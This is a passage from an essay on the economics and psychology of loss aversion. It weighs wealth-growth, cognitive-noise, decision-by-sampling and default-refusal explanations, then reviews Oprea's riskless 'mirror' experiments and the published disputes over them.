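A theory of loss aversion should therefore explain not only why λ averages 2, but also why the effect is weak or absent for small, balanced bets, why it grows with the stakes, and why it depends so much on how the choice is presented.

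### Protecting wealth over the long run

One theory is that loss aversion protects people from ruin. The physicist Ole Peters gives the example of a coin toss that increases a person's wealth by 50% on heads and reduces it by 40% on tails. The average result is a 5% gain, but someone who wins once and loses once ends up with 90% of their starting wealth (1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9). After twenty tosses, players who started with $1,000 have $2,653 on average because a few of them were very lucky, while the typical player, with ten wins and ten losses, has $349.

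A person who repeatedly bets a share of their wealth should therefore look at how fast it grows over time. They should be undecided about a bet when a win followed by a loss brings them back to where they started. With wealth W and an even chance of winning G or losing L, this means (W + G)(W − L) = W² if they bet the same shares each time. Solving for G/L gives

**λ = 1 + G/W**

So a λ above 1 does follow, but its size depends on how much of the person's wealth is at stake. Someone who is undecided about a coin flip that wins $20 or loses $10 has a λ of 2, which would require their total wealth to be $20. With $10,000, λ would be 1.002, and they should accept a coin flip that risks $10 for a gain of just over $10.01. Maximizing growth is the same as maximizing the average logarithm of wealth, which is a curved utility function, so Rabin's argument applies here too.

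The theory does better at explaining why λ rises with the stakes. The table compares Zeif and Yechiam's results with the formula for someone who has $200 and someone who has $20,000.

| Gain in the bet | Measured λ | Formula with $200 | Formula with $20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 0.92 | 1.03 | 1.000 |
| $40 | 1.16 | 1.20 | 1.002 |
| $100 | 1.54 | 1.50 | 1.005 |

People behave roughly as if $200 were all they had. This might make sense for someone who treats the bet as part of a month's spending money and can't easily draw on anything else. But many theories can fit three averages, and participants in at least the first two studies got $1 whatever they chose. The increase may also come partly from the averaging. A λ of 2 and a λ of 0.5 average 1.25, although they differ from neutrality by the same factor in opposite directions. This matters more when the losses in a list are far apart,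 and in one of the balanced studies the losses in the $100 list ran from $25 to $175.

Extra weight on losses is also a poor way to protect wealth. A person with a λ of 2 would refuse Peters's toss at any size, because the gain is only 1.25 times the loss. Someone trying to grow their wealth would bet less instead. If they put a quarter of their wealth into the toss, a win would add 12.5% and a loss would take away 10%, and their wealth would grow by about 0.6% per toss. A rule about the size of bets, such as "never risk more than I can afford to lose", is easy to follow and protects wealth without giving up small favourable bets.

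Small losses can still have large consequences for people with very little money. Suppose that losing $10 creates a 25% chance of a $40 overdraft fee. The loss then costs $20 on average, so even someone who weights gains and losses equally can sensibly refuse an even-odds bet to win less than $20. The fee is a later cost in the sense used earlier, so we should count it only once, either as a fee or as extra weight on the loss. This explanation predicts that the same person would accept the bet after payday.

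### Noisy impressions of amounts

Khaw and colleagues start from a limit on perception instead. People who glance at a cloud of dots can't tell exactly how many there are, and their errors grow in proportion to the number. Evidence suggests that written numbers also produce approximate impressions. Khaw and colleagues show that this random imprecision, called cognitive noise, can make people look averse to risk even if they only want as much money as possible.

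In their model, an amount X produces an impression r, which is the logarithm of X plus a random error with standard deviation ν. From experience, the person expects the logarithms of amounts to follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Because the impression is unreliable, the best estimate of X lies somewhere between the impression and a typical amount:

**best estimate of X = e^(α + βr), where β = σ²/(σ² + ν²)**

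The constant α depends on what amounts the person expects. With any noise, β is less than 1, so doubling an amount less than doubles its estimate. This is sensible caution, like moving a prediction of monthly data use only part of the way towards a single month's record.

Now suppose the person can have C dollars for certain or a chance p of winning X. They should gamble if p times the estimate of X is more than the estimate of C. Taking logarithms, this happens when the impression of X exceeds the impression of C by at least (1/β) × log(1/p). The person is therefore equally likely to choose either option when

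**X/C = (1/p)^(1/β)**

A gamble is fair when X/C = 1/p. Since 1/β is greater than 1, the person needs a higher ratio. They underestimate how much larger X is than C, so the gamble looks worse to them than it is.

Khaw and colleagues tested this with 20 people at Columbia University, who each made several hundred choices. The gamble always had a 58% chance of paying out, and the certain amounts ranged from $5.55 to $31.40. In the curve fitted to everyone's choices, people needed a prize of about $22 to give up a certain $10, while a fair prize would have been $17.24. This corresponds to a β of about 0.69. As the model predicts, the ratio between the two amounts mattered much more than their size. This is also why Rabin's argument doesn't apply to the model, in which people can be cautious about small gambles without being absurdly cautious about large ones.

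But nobody could lose money in these gambles, so the results show risk aversion, not loss aversion. In an even bet to gain G or lose L, the person should accept if their estimate of G is higher than their estimate of L. If they expect gains and losses to be of similar size and perceive them equally well, α and β are the same for both. The estimates are then distorted in the same way, so the larger amount still tends to look larger. The person accepts more often than not whenever G is greater than L, so λ is 1.

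Noise produces mistakes in such bets. With a ν of 0.2, for instance, a person would refuse an even chance of winning $11 or losing $10 about 37% of the time. But they would be just as likely to accept an even chance of winning $10 or losing $11, so random errors alone don't make people favour refusing.

To get loss aversion, the model needs a difference between gains and losses. Khaw and colleagues show in an appendix that λ rises above 1 if people expect losses to be larger or more variable than gains. In that case, they adjust their estimates of losses towards a higher typical amount. If losses are larger but equally variable in proportion to their size, the person is undecided when

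**G/L = (typical loss / typical gain)^(ν²/σ²)**

With the β of 0.69, the exponent is about 0.44. For G/L to be 2, people would have to expect losses nearly five times as large as gains. Khaw and colleagues say their theory allows for loss aversion but doesn't require it, and they leave open whether people have such expectations.

There is also a simpler problem, which is that noise should matter less for an even chance of winning $11 or losing $10 than for a 58% chance of $22. Khaw and colleagues don't think noise would lead anyone to choose $20 over $22, because people can compare the two numbers exactly. They expect noise to matter when the answer isn't obvious. But to see that the even bet is favourable, a person only has to notice that 11 is more than 10, which makes it one of the easiest risky choices.

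A later paper, *Cognitive Imprecision and Stake-Dependent Risk Attitudes* (Khaw, Li and Woodford, 2022), adds noise in how people perceive probabilities. Its model accounts for several other patterns that prospect theory describes, including why people take risks to avoid a likely loss but buy insurance against an unlikely one. Each lottery in the paper's experiment involved only possible gains or only possible losses, so the experiment didn't test λ. In *Behavioral Signatures of Cognitive Noise*, Oprea and Woodford (2026) review the growing evidence for such models and conclude that many well-known biases may be the best response to imprecise information. That may be right about risk aversion with gains, but the explanation of loss aversion depends on an assumption about typical losses, which researchers would have to measure separately.

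### Comparing amounts with memories

In 2006, Neil Stewart, Nick Chater and Gordon Brown proposed a different mechanism, decision by sampling. In their theory, people have no stable scale for the value of money. They recall a few similar amounts and judge a new amount by how many of these it exceeds. A $10 loss feels serious if it is larger than most losses a person remembers.

Loss aversion follows if small losses are more common than small gains. Most people pay for coffee, bus tickets and groceries several times a week, but receive money less often and in larger amounts. Stewart and colleagues found this pattern in records of payments into and out of bank accounts. Suppose a person remembers losses of $1, $2, $3, $5, $7, $9, $15, $30, $60 and $200, and gains exactly twice as large. A $10 loss is larger than six of the losses, but a $10 gain is larger than only three of the gains. A gain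 must be more than $18 to be larger than six of them. The person will therefore want almost $20 to risk losing $10, so λ is about 2.

In decision by sampling, people are loss averse because the losses they know are smaller than the gains, whereas in the noise model they are loss averse only if they expect losses to be larger or more variable than gains. An experimenter can test the two theories against each other by changing the amounts people see.

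Walasek and Stewart ran such an experiment in 2015, although they designed it to test only decision by sampling. They offered people many even bets and gave different groups different ranges of gains and losses. The table shows the λ that each theory predicts if amounts are spread evenly over the range, people adapt fully to them, and the noise is the same as in the Columbia experiment.

| Gains up to | Losses up to | Decision by sampling | Noise model |
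|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | $20 | 2.0 | 0.74 |
| $40 | $40 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| $20 | $40 | 0.5 | 1.36 |

Walasek and Stewart found loss aversion when the gains had the wider range. It disappeared when the ranges were equal. When the losses had the wider range, people gave gains more weight than losses. The direction of these changes fits decision by sampling and contradicts the noise model, at least if people adjust their expectations to the experiment.

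Quentin André and Bart de Langhe objected that each group's λ came from a different set of bets. Different bets can produce different estimates even if everyone decides the same way. For example, suppose a person weights gains and losses equally but accepts a bet only if the gain is at least $5 more than the loss. They will be undecided about a bet to win $15 or lose $10, which gives a λ of 1.5, and about a bet to win $35 or lose $30, which gives a λ of 1.17. When André and de Langhe used only the bets that all the groups had seen, the differences in λ disappeared.

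Walasek, Mullett and Stewart agreed with this in their reply, but pointed out that the groups had accepted these shared bets at very different rates, in the direction that decision by sampling predicts. They also showed that estimates of λ based on decisions to accept or refuse bets are unreliable. Even random halves of the same set of bets gave different estimates. The surrounding amounts clearly affect whether people take a bet, but we can't tell from these experiments whether those amounts change the weight people put on losses or just make them more willing to accept.

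Even if decision by sampling is correct, the effort people save by judging an amount against a few memories doesn't justify the loss aversion that results. They go wrong by comparing a loss with other losses and a gain with other gains, then treating the two ranks as if they were on the same scale. If they compared both amounts with a single set of memories, ignoring whether each was a gain or a loss, a larger gain would never rank below a smaller loss. This would remove the loss aversion without requiring more comparisons. If people can do this, saving effort doesn't justify loss aversion, because an equally easy method would have done better. If they can't, because their memory keeps gains and losses apart, that is a further limit that needs its own evidence.

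### Refusing by default

A person may also lean towards refusing a bet before they have looked at the amounts. In *Psychological mechanisms of loss aversion*, Zhao, Walasek and Bhatia separate this tendency from two other possible ones: giving losses more weight, and subtracting a fixed amount from the value of every bet. They use the drift-diffusion model, in which evidence builds up until it reaches a boundary. The other two tendencies affect the evidence for as long as the person is thinking. An initial lean only moves the starting point closer to the boundary for refusing, so it matters less as the evidence builds up.

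Suppose the boundaries are at 1 for accepting and −1 for refusing, and the noise is 1 when time is measured in seconds. The evidence drifts upwards by 0.1 a second for each dollar by which the gain exceeds the loss, so gains and losses have equal weight. The table compares a neutral person, who starts at 0, with one who starts at −0.3.

| | Starts at 0 | Starts at −0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts win $10 / lose $10 | 50% | 35% |
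| Accepts win $11 / lose $10 | 55% | 40% |
| Accepts win $20 / lose $10 | 88% | 77% |
| Average time to refuse win $10 / lose $10 | 1.00 seconds | 0.77 seconds |
| Average time to accept win $10 / lose $10 | 1.00 seconds | 1.17 seconds |

The person who leans towards refusing is undecided when the gain is about $13.20 and the loss is $10. A researcher who looked only at the choices would calculate a λ of 1.32, although this person gives losses no extra weight. Response times can distinguish this initial lean from loss aversion. Someone with no initial lean should take equally long to accept and refuse the same bet, whatever weight they give to losses, while someone who starts closer to refusing should refuse it faster than they accept it.

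Zhao and colleagues tested this in two preregistered experiments, measuring how long people took to accept or refuse even bets. The model fitted the data much better when it allowed for an initial lean, which also explained the main patterns in the response times. They conclude that loss aversion has several causes and that this lean is a fundamental one. The lean would also help explain why Zeif and Yechiam found a higher λ when people accepted or refused a bet (1.00) than when they chose between the bet and getting nothing (0.84).

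This lean can be a good rule. The person who refused every extended warranty did well because most warranties were bad. Many bets are bad too, since the people who offer them usually expect to profit. Suppose a good bet means winning $20 or losing $10, and a bad bet means winning $10 or losing $20. Starting at −0.3 is then right for someone who expects about 35% of the bets they meet to be good. They decide faster on average and avoid more bad bets, but they miss some good ones.

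If the lean toward rejecting bets is a sensible response to bad offers, it should weaken when the offers improve. In their second experiment, Zhao and colleagues gave two groups some of the same bets but made the rest more attractive for one group. They found that the lean reflected how good people expected the bets to be, and could change even when people valued the amounts the same way. This is better evidence for a useful rule than a high λ would be, because it shows people adapting the rule to their situation.

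However, the lean can't explain Zeif and Yechiam's finding that λ rises with the stakes. If the evidence depends on the difference in dollars, as in the example, a fixed lean matters less as the stakes rise. The person who wants $13.20 to risk $10 would want about $103.20 to risk $100, so their λ would fall from 1.32 to 1.03. A modeller could prevent this fall by making the evidence depend on the ratio of gain to loss, but λ would then stay the same at all stakes.

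The lean is also a weaker reason to refuse once a person has read the offer. Turning down a stranger's bet without listening saves time and probably avoids a bad deal. But someone who has understood that the coin is fair and that they would win $20 or lose $10 has already done the thinking that the rule was meant to save. They can't defend refusing the bet by pointing out that the rule usually works, just as the traveller can't defend ignoring an excellent hotel room she has noticed because her list excludes it.

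### What loss aversion saves and what it protects

Refusing by default is the only one of the four explanations in which turning down favourable bets may save enough thought to make up for the missed gains. It works where most offers are bad and examining them takes effort. Strictly speaking, it isn't loss aversion, because the person doesn't give losses any extra weight. Some of what researchers have reported as a λ of 2 may be this kind of refusal.

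In this explanation, loss aversion protects the long-run growth of a person's wealth. The aim of long-run growth justifies caution when a loss would take a large share of what the person has, or would trigger further costs such as an overdraft fee. It justifies almost no caution about losing $10 for someone who has $10,000.

In the other two explanations, loss aversion neither saves effort nor protects the person. Cognitive noise can make caution about risky gains sensible, but it produces loss aversion only if people also expect losses to be larger or more variable than gains. Decision by sampling produces loss aversion through a low-effort method, but a person could use the same method and avoid this error by judging gains and losses against the same memories.

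None of the four justifies refusing the $20 and $10 toss when a person has ample savings, understands the bet and trusts the coin. That person may simply hate losing money. If so, the unpleasantness of losing counts as part of the quality of the outcome, but it has nothing to do with the cost of thinking.

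## Experiments that keep the difficulty and remove the risk of loss

A person may refuse an even chance of winning $20 or losing $10 because they hate losing money, or because they find it hard to judge the bet's value and want to be safe. An experimenter can tell these reasons apart by offering something that is as hard to value as the bet but carries no risk. Oprea did this in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (2024) with deterministic mirrors, which are sure payments described using the same components as a lottery.

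### One hundred boxes and two ways of paying

Each task in Oprea's experiment describes 100 boxes and has two versions, which differ only in the payment rule. In one task, 90 boxes contain $25 and the other ten are empty. In the lottery version, the computer opens one box at random and pays what is inside, so the participant has a 90% chance of $25. In the mirror version, the computer opens all the boxes, adds up the money and divides by 100, so the participant gets $22.50 for certain.

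Participants valued the boxes by filling in a price list. In each row they chose between the boxes and a sure amount, which rose by $1 with each row. Someone who prefers the boxes to $17 but prefers $18 to the boxes values them at about $17.50. In the lottery, that low a value may reflect a reasonable dislike of risk, but in the mirror the person has turned down a certain $22.50 for a certain $18.

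Two further tasks measured loss aversion. In one, 50 boxes contained a loss of $10 and the other 50 contained a gain that rose by $2 from row to row. In each row, participants chose between the boxes and a sure $0. The other task was the same, but with a loss of $15. A person with a λ of 2, who wants at least $20 to risk losing $10, would refuse the boxes in every row of this table.

| Gain in half the boxes | Loss in the other half | Lottery pays | Mirror pays | Given up by refusing the mirror |
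|---|---|---|---|---|
| $12 | $10 | $12 or −$10 | $1 | $1 |
| $14 | $10 | $14 or −$10 | $2 | $2 |
| $16 | $10 | $16 or −$10 | $3 | $3 |
| $18 | $10 | $18 or −$10 | $4 | $4 |

Someone who hates losing may have a good reason to refuse these lotteries, but that reason doesn't apply to the mirrors, because each pays more than zero whatever happens. A mirror loses money only when the gain is smaller than the loss, and everyone should refuse it then.

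The main experiment had 184 online participants. Each did all the lotteries in one block and all the mirrors in another, in random order, and didn't know during the first block that the payment rule would change.

### Similar choices with and without risk

In the lotteries, Oprea found a λ between 1.5 and nearly 2. People made much the same choices in the mirrors, where loss aversion was about 80% as strong. For example, suppose people demand an average gain of $18 to accept the lottery with the $10 loss. This is $8 more than someone who weights gains and losses equally would need. If loss aversion is 80% as strong in the mirror, the extra amount falls to $6.40 and λ falls from 1.8 to 1.64.

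The other tasks tested a well-known prediction of prospect theory. People overvalue small chances of a gain and undervalue large ones, and they pay too much to avoid a small chance of a loss and too little to avoid a large one. This pattern was about 97% as strong in the mirrors, even though they involve no element of chance.

The same people also tended to deviate in both versions. Across participants, the strength of these patterns in lotteries correlated with their strength in mirrors at 0.62, and the correlation was similar for loss aversion alone. For 59% of participants, the patterns appeared in the mirrors and were no stronger in the lotteries. Only 14% showed them in the lotteries alone.

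Difficult arithmetic doesn't seem to explain this. In another version, Oprea gave 90 people four boxes instead of 100, and in some tasks replaced the $25 with $20 to make the division easier, but the valuations hardly changed. The patterns were stronger in people who decided quickly, gave inconsistent answers to repeated questions or said they had paid little attention. Oprea suggests that people first decide whether to value the boxes carefully or casually, and that many do it casually to avoid the effort of setting up the problem.

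He doesn't rule out that some people really dislike losses. That dislike could explain the remaining 20%, but so could the added difficulty of thinking about risk. In an earlier experiment, Alejandro Martínez-Marquina, Muriel Niederle and Emanuel Vespa found that people often bid too much for an object of uncertain value. Overbidding was 20 percentage points less common when the object's value was certain.

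A version with 113 students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, gives clearer evidence of a real dislike of losses. The students had more training than the online participants and five times the incentives, and their loss aversion was only 54% as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries. The gap was wider than it was online because the students were more loss averse than the online participants in the lotteries but not in the mirrors.

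### Did participants understand the mirrors?

Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu reanalysed Oprea's data in 2025 and concluded that the experiment had confused most participants. Simonsohn summarized their critique on Data Colada, a blog about research methods.

Before each block, participants answered four questions about a set of 100 boxes, 50 containing $16 and 50 empty. They had to give the chance of receiving $16, $8, $4 and nothing. The correct answers were 50% for $16 and 50% for nothing in the lottery, and 100% for $8 in the mirror. Participants could try again until they got each answer right, and 75% of them made at least one error.

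The remaining 25% behaved quite differently from the full group. Their median valuation was correct for the mirrors but followed prospect theory for the lotteries. This suggests that people who understand the task treat a risky payment differently from a sure one.

About 21% of participants also contradicted themselves by valuing a smaller chance of $25 more highly than a larger one, or by making a similar error, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments. Even among participants who made no errors on the questions, the rate was 12.4%, higher than the overall rate in any of the earlier studies the critics examined.

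The results for loss aversion among error-free participants depend on how one summarizes them. The median error-free participant was loss averse in the lotteries and close to neutral in the mirrors. The critics also counted the error-free participants who demanded both more than $10 to accept a $10 loss and more than $15 to accept a $15 loss, and found significantly more of them in the lotteries than in the mirrors. But Oprea (2025) points out in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)* that the average error-free participant was still loss averse in the mirrors.

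### How random answers imitate the pattern

The average and the median can differ this much if a minority of people answer carelessly. Suppose three quarters of participants value every mirror correctly, and the rest pick a row of the price list at random. For the boxes with $25, the list runs from $0 to $25, so random answers average $12.50 whatever the right answer is. For the loss-aversion task, suppose the list offers gains from $0 to $40.

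| Mirror | Correct answer | Average random answer | Average of the whole group | Median of the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 boxes with $25 | $2.50 | $12.50 | $5.00 | $2.50 |
| 90 boxes with $25 | $22.50 | $12.50 | $20.00 | $22.50 |
| 10 boxes with −$25 | −$2.50 | −$12.50 | −$5.00 | −$2.50 |
| 90 boxes with −$25 | −$22.50 | −$12.50 | −$20.00 | −$22.50 |
| Gain needed to accept a $10 loss | $10 | $20 | $12.50 | $10 |

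On average, this group overvalues the small gain, undervalues the large one, does the reverse with losses and has a λ of 1.25. Yet nobody in it has any of the attitudes that prospect theory describes, since most members value the options correctly and the rest answer without paying attention to them.

Careless answers could also produce the correlation between lotteries and mirrors. Someone who answers at random in one block will probably do so in the other and be far from the expected value in both, while a careful person will be closer in both. The two sets of deviations will then correlate even if careful people have reasons for refusing lotteries that don't apply to mirrors.

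In the loss-aversion task, the effect of random answers depends on the range of gains listed. If the gains ran from $0 to $20, random answers would average $10 and λ would be 1. Zeif and Yechiam showed that unbalanced lists of bets can exaggerate loss aversion in the same way.

### Oprea's reply

Oprea replied that the comprehension questions were meant to teach people the payment rule, not to measure whether they had learned it. Participants had no incentive to get them right the first time. The error rate on the mirror questions fell by more than half from the first to the last, and only 10% of participants answered as if a mirror were a lottery on every question that could reveal this mistake.

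He also points out that people who made more errors on the questions deviated more in both the lotteries and the mirrors. Mistaking a mirror for a lottery would affect only the mirrors, so this looks more like a general lack of effort. That seems right for most of the errors, although some participants may have been both careless and confused.

Oprea argues that the median hides most of what happened. Among error-free participants, the average deviation in the mirrors was statistically significant and in the direction of prospect theory in every task he analysed, including both loss-aversion tasks. The correlation between lotteries and mirrors was about as strong as in the full group, and about three quarters of all deviations were in the direction that prospect theory predicts.

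The last figure is weaker evidence than it seems. In the tasks with only gains or only losses, random answers would put about 83% of the deviations on that side, because the correct answers are near the ends of the lists and there is more room for error towards the middle. The correlation among error-free participants is better evidence, but their rate of self-contradiction suggests that at least some of them answered the questions carefully and the price lists carelessly.

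Oprea accepts that random answers may be part of the explanation. In *Reply to Data Colada*, he says he designed the mirrors to detect exactly this behaviour. If someone guesses because valuing the boxes takes too much effort, the guess is one of the shortcuts he was looking for. Simonsohn answers that Oprea's experiment was far more confusing than earlier ones, so the amount of guessing in it is weak evidence of how much people guessed in those.

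Both points seem correct. The mirrors show that careless valuation can look like loss aversion, but we can't use them to work out how much of the average λ of about 2 in other studies comes from carelessness. Many of those studies ask people to accept or refuse single bets, where random answers push the acceptance rate towards 50% rather than valuations towards the middle of a list.

Both sides also subtracted each person's deviations in the mirrors from their deviations in the lotteries. Simonsohn reports that error-free participants still followed prospect theory after this subtraction, while the others did not. Oprea replies that the remainder is very small compared with the original deviations. But if lotteries are harder to value than mirrors, part of the remainder could still come from difficulty, and the subtraction would overstate people's real dislike of risk.

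### Choosing between two options

A simpler experiment replaces price lists with a choice between two options, such as a sure $2.50 and a 10% chance of $25. Random answers move every choice towards an even split, so they can't make small chances look attractive and large ones unattractive.

George Wu, one of the four critics, used choices of this kind to compare lotteries with mirrors. In the results that Data Colada highlights, people took more risks for unlikely gains than for likely ones in the lotteries, but the mirrors showed no such difference. The lottery results didn't fit prospect theory perfectly, since only about half of the participants took the 10% chance, but they clearly differed from the mirror results.

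Ferdinand Vieider also used simple choices and got the opposite result. According to Oprea, people in Vieider's experiment chose between mirrors nearly the same way they chose between lotteries, and few contradicted themselves. So price lists and confused participants can't fully explain why people sometimes treat mirrors like lotteries. The Wu results that Simonsohn describes involve gains, so they don't settle whether people would be loss averse in simple choices about mirrors.

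### Whether the mirrors count against prospect theory

Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, accepts that people may show the same patterns in mirrors and in lotteries, but disagrees with the many readers who concluded that prospect theory is wrong. Kahneman and Tversky never said the behaviour they described was rational, and wrote in 1979 that it must lead to "normatively unacceptable consequences". They also did not confine it to risk, and based their theory partly on general features of perception, such as the way people judge temperature or brightness by comparison with what they are used to. If so, finding the same patterns in sure payments supports the theory.

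Wakker argues by analogy that attitudes to risk can share their causes with other judgements and still be attitudes to risk, just as humans share most of their genes with other apes and are still human.

Part of the disagreement is about the word "preference". Economists usually use it for whatever a person chooses, while Oprea uses it only for what would be best for the person by their own standards. By his definition, saying that loss aversion isn't a true preference means that it is often a mistake, and Wakker thinks Kahneman and Tversky would have agreed. Oprea comes close to this in his replies, where he says he is supporting an old interpretation of prospect theory as a description of the shortcuts people use when a lottery is hard to value.

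Wakker's objection is a convincing defence of prospect theory as a description of how people choose. It also makes the theory less useful for defending loss-averse choices, because an accurate description of what people do doesn't show that they are right to do it.

### Three ways to find mistaken choices

Mirrors are one of several methods researchers use to identify mistaken choices. *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) compared three of these methods in experiments with more than 4,000 people and found that their results conflict.

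In the main experiment, 999 people chose between a sure amount and a chance of $30. The sure amount was always $1 more or $1 less than the gamble's average payoff. For a 50% chance of $30, for example, it was $16 or $14. Someone who cared only about average winnings would take the sure amount half the time, but people took it about three quarters of the time. Bernheim and colleagues wanted to know whether this caution was a mistake.

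One method is to check whether people understand their options by having them fill in a table of each option's chances and payments. Participants got 11% of the tables for risky choices wrong. They took the sure amount 75% of the time when their table was right and 67% when it was wrong. People who understood the choice were more cautious, so this method gives no reason to call caution a mistake.

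Another method is to ask people how confident they are in each choice. They took the sure amount 43% of the time when their confidence was below 50 out of 100, and 78% of the time otherwise. If low confidence is a sign of a mistake, the mistake was gambling rather than taking the sure amount.

For their third method, Bernheim and colleagues used Oprea's approach and made riskless versions of the same choices. Every possible draw paid the same amount, but participants had to calculate it from a formula. In the group that filled in the tables only after making all their choices, people took the option that looked like the safe one 64% of the time, although it paid more only half the time, so by this method their caution counts as a mistake.

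| Method | Sign of a mistake | Verdict on caution about small gambles |
|---|---|---|
| Check understanding | Wrong account of the options | No evidence of a mistake |
| Ask about confidence | Low confidence | Gambling is the mistake |
| Compare with riskless tasks | Same pattern without risk | Caution is the mistake |

None of the methods is reliable enough to overrule the other two. Checking understanding missed about a quarter of the plain mistakes in the riskless tasks. Some people wrote down both payments correctly and still chose the smaller one. When only one option required a calculation, 68% of these errors favoured the option that didn't. Bernheim and colleagues suggest that people may not have trusted their own sums. Someone could choose a sure $0 over Oprea's $3 mirror for the same reason, and checking the sum would then help them more than learning to worry less about losses.

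The comparison with riskless tasks had a different problem, which was that some participants apparently thought these tasks were risky. When participants filled in the tables before choosing, the pattern became much weaker in the riskless tasks but stayed just as strong in the risky ones. Bernheim and colleagues also tried to reduce confusion by reminding people in a red box that a task involved no risk, and again found little similarity between the two kinds of task once people understood them. They conclude that most of the similarity came from people who misunderstood the riskless tasks. This supports the critique of Oprea's experiment, although they presented the tasks differently and studied caution about gains, not loss aversion.

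Researchers also dispute what low confidence means. For half of the risky choices that people were unsure about, their top-rated reason was that they couldn't know what they would get. Bernheim and colleagues take this as evidence that people were thinking about the outcome instead of the quality of their decision. Enke and Graeber (2026), in *A Note on “When Are Decisions Improvable?”*, repeated the survey with 206 people and asked those who gave this reason what they meant. When it was their main reason, 74% said that not knowing the outcome made them unsure which option they preferred. People therefore seem to have understood the question, but Enke and Graeber agree that low confidence alone is not a reliable sign of a mistake.

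### Mistakes that may be worth making

The dispute is about both whether loss-averse choices are mistakes and whether such mistakes could still be the best use of limited thought. Oprea's answer to the first question doesn't settle the second. He says in a footnote that calling a choice a mistake doesn't rule out that it is optimal once the effort of processing information is taken into account.

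Bernheim and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by calling a choice improvable if someone with the same information and goals, but perfect ability to calculate, would choose differently. They don't count an improvable choice as a mistake if it came from a shortcut worth taking. This is close to the distinction between a locally suboptimal choice and a globally rational one. Refusing a mirror that pays $3 is locally suboptimal for anyone who wants money, but refusing the matching lottery may not be if the person hates losing enough.

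We can estimate what mistakes on the mirrors cost. A participant with a λ of 2 gives up $1, $2, $3 and $4 in the four rows of the table above, or $10 in total. If the list has twenty rows and the computer picks one at random, the average loss is 50 cents. But participants in the main experiment had only a one in five chance of a bonus, which depended on one of 28 lists, so the expected loss per list was about a third of a cent. At their average pay of $13.11 an hour, they earned that in about one second. Even if they lost as much on all fourteen mirror lists, the total would be 5 cents, or about 14 seconds' pay.

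With so little at stake, it may well have been sensible for someone who needed another minute to understand the payment rule to answer casually instead. That defence is weaker for someone who had already understood it. Half of the boxes contain the gain and half the loss, so the mirror pays more than zero whenever the gain is larger than the loss. Comparing the two numbers takes hardly any time and gives the right answer in every row.

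We can't assume that the same defence applies to larger decisions. Testing this would require raising the stakes while keeping the task and the participants the same. Oprea's student version raised the stakes but also changed the participants and their training. The tendency to overvalue small chances and undervalue large ones was weaker in both lotteries and mirrors, which fits the idea that people think harder when the stakes are higher. But loss aversion in the lotteries was stronger, which we wouldn't expect if loss aversion were mainly a way to save effort.

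Enke and Graeber propose a middle position, in which many apparent biases are reasonable responses to imperfect information about one's own preferences. They compare two people who are unsure about a gamble. One knows exactly how much they dislike risk but can't work out which option suits them, so someone better at calculating could improve their choice. The other doesn't know how much they dislike risk and chooses as well as possible given that uncertainty, so an adviser with the same information would make the same choice. Someone who isn't sure how bad a $100 loss would feel may be like the second person, and refusing the bet could then be reasonable without reflecting a settled preference.

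Oprea and Woodford make a similar argument about cognitive noise, but add that the brain adapts its use of limited capacity to the situation. This could explain why seemingly irrelevant details affect choices so much. In Oprea's experiments, asking people to type in a price instead of filling in a list changed their valuations about four times as much as removing the risk did. However, a choice can be the best response to a vague impression even when the person could easily have formed a clearer one.
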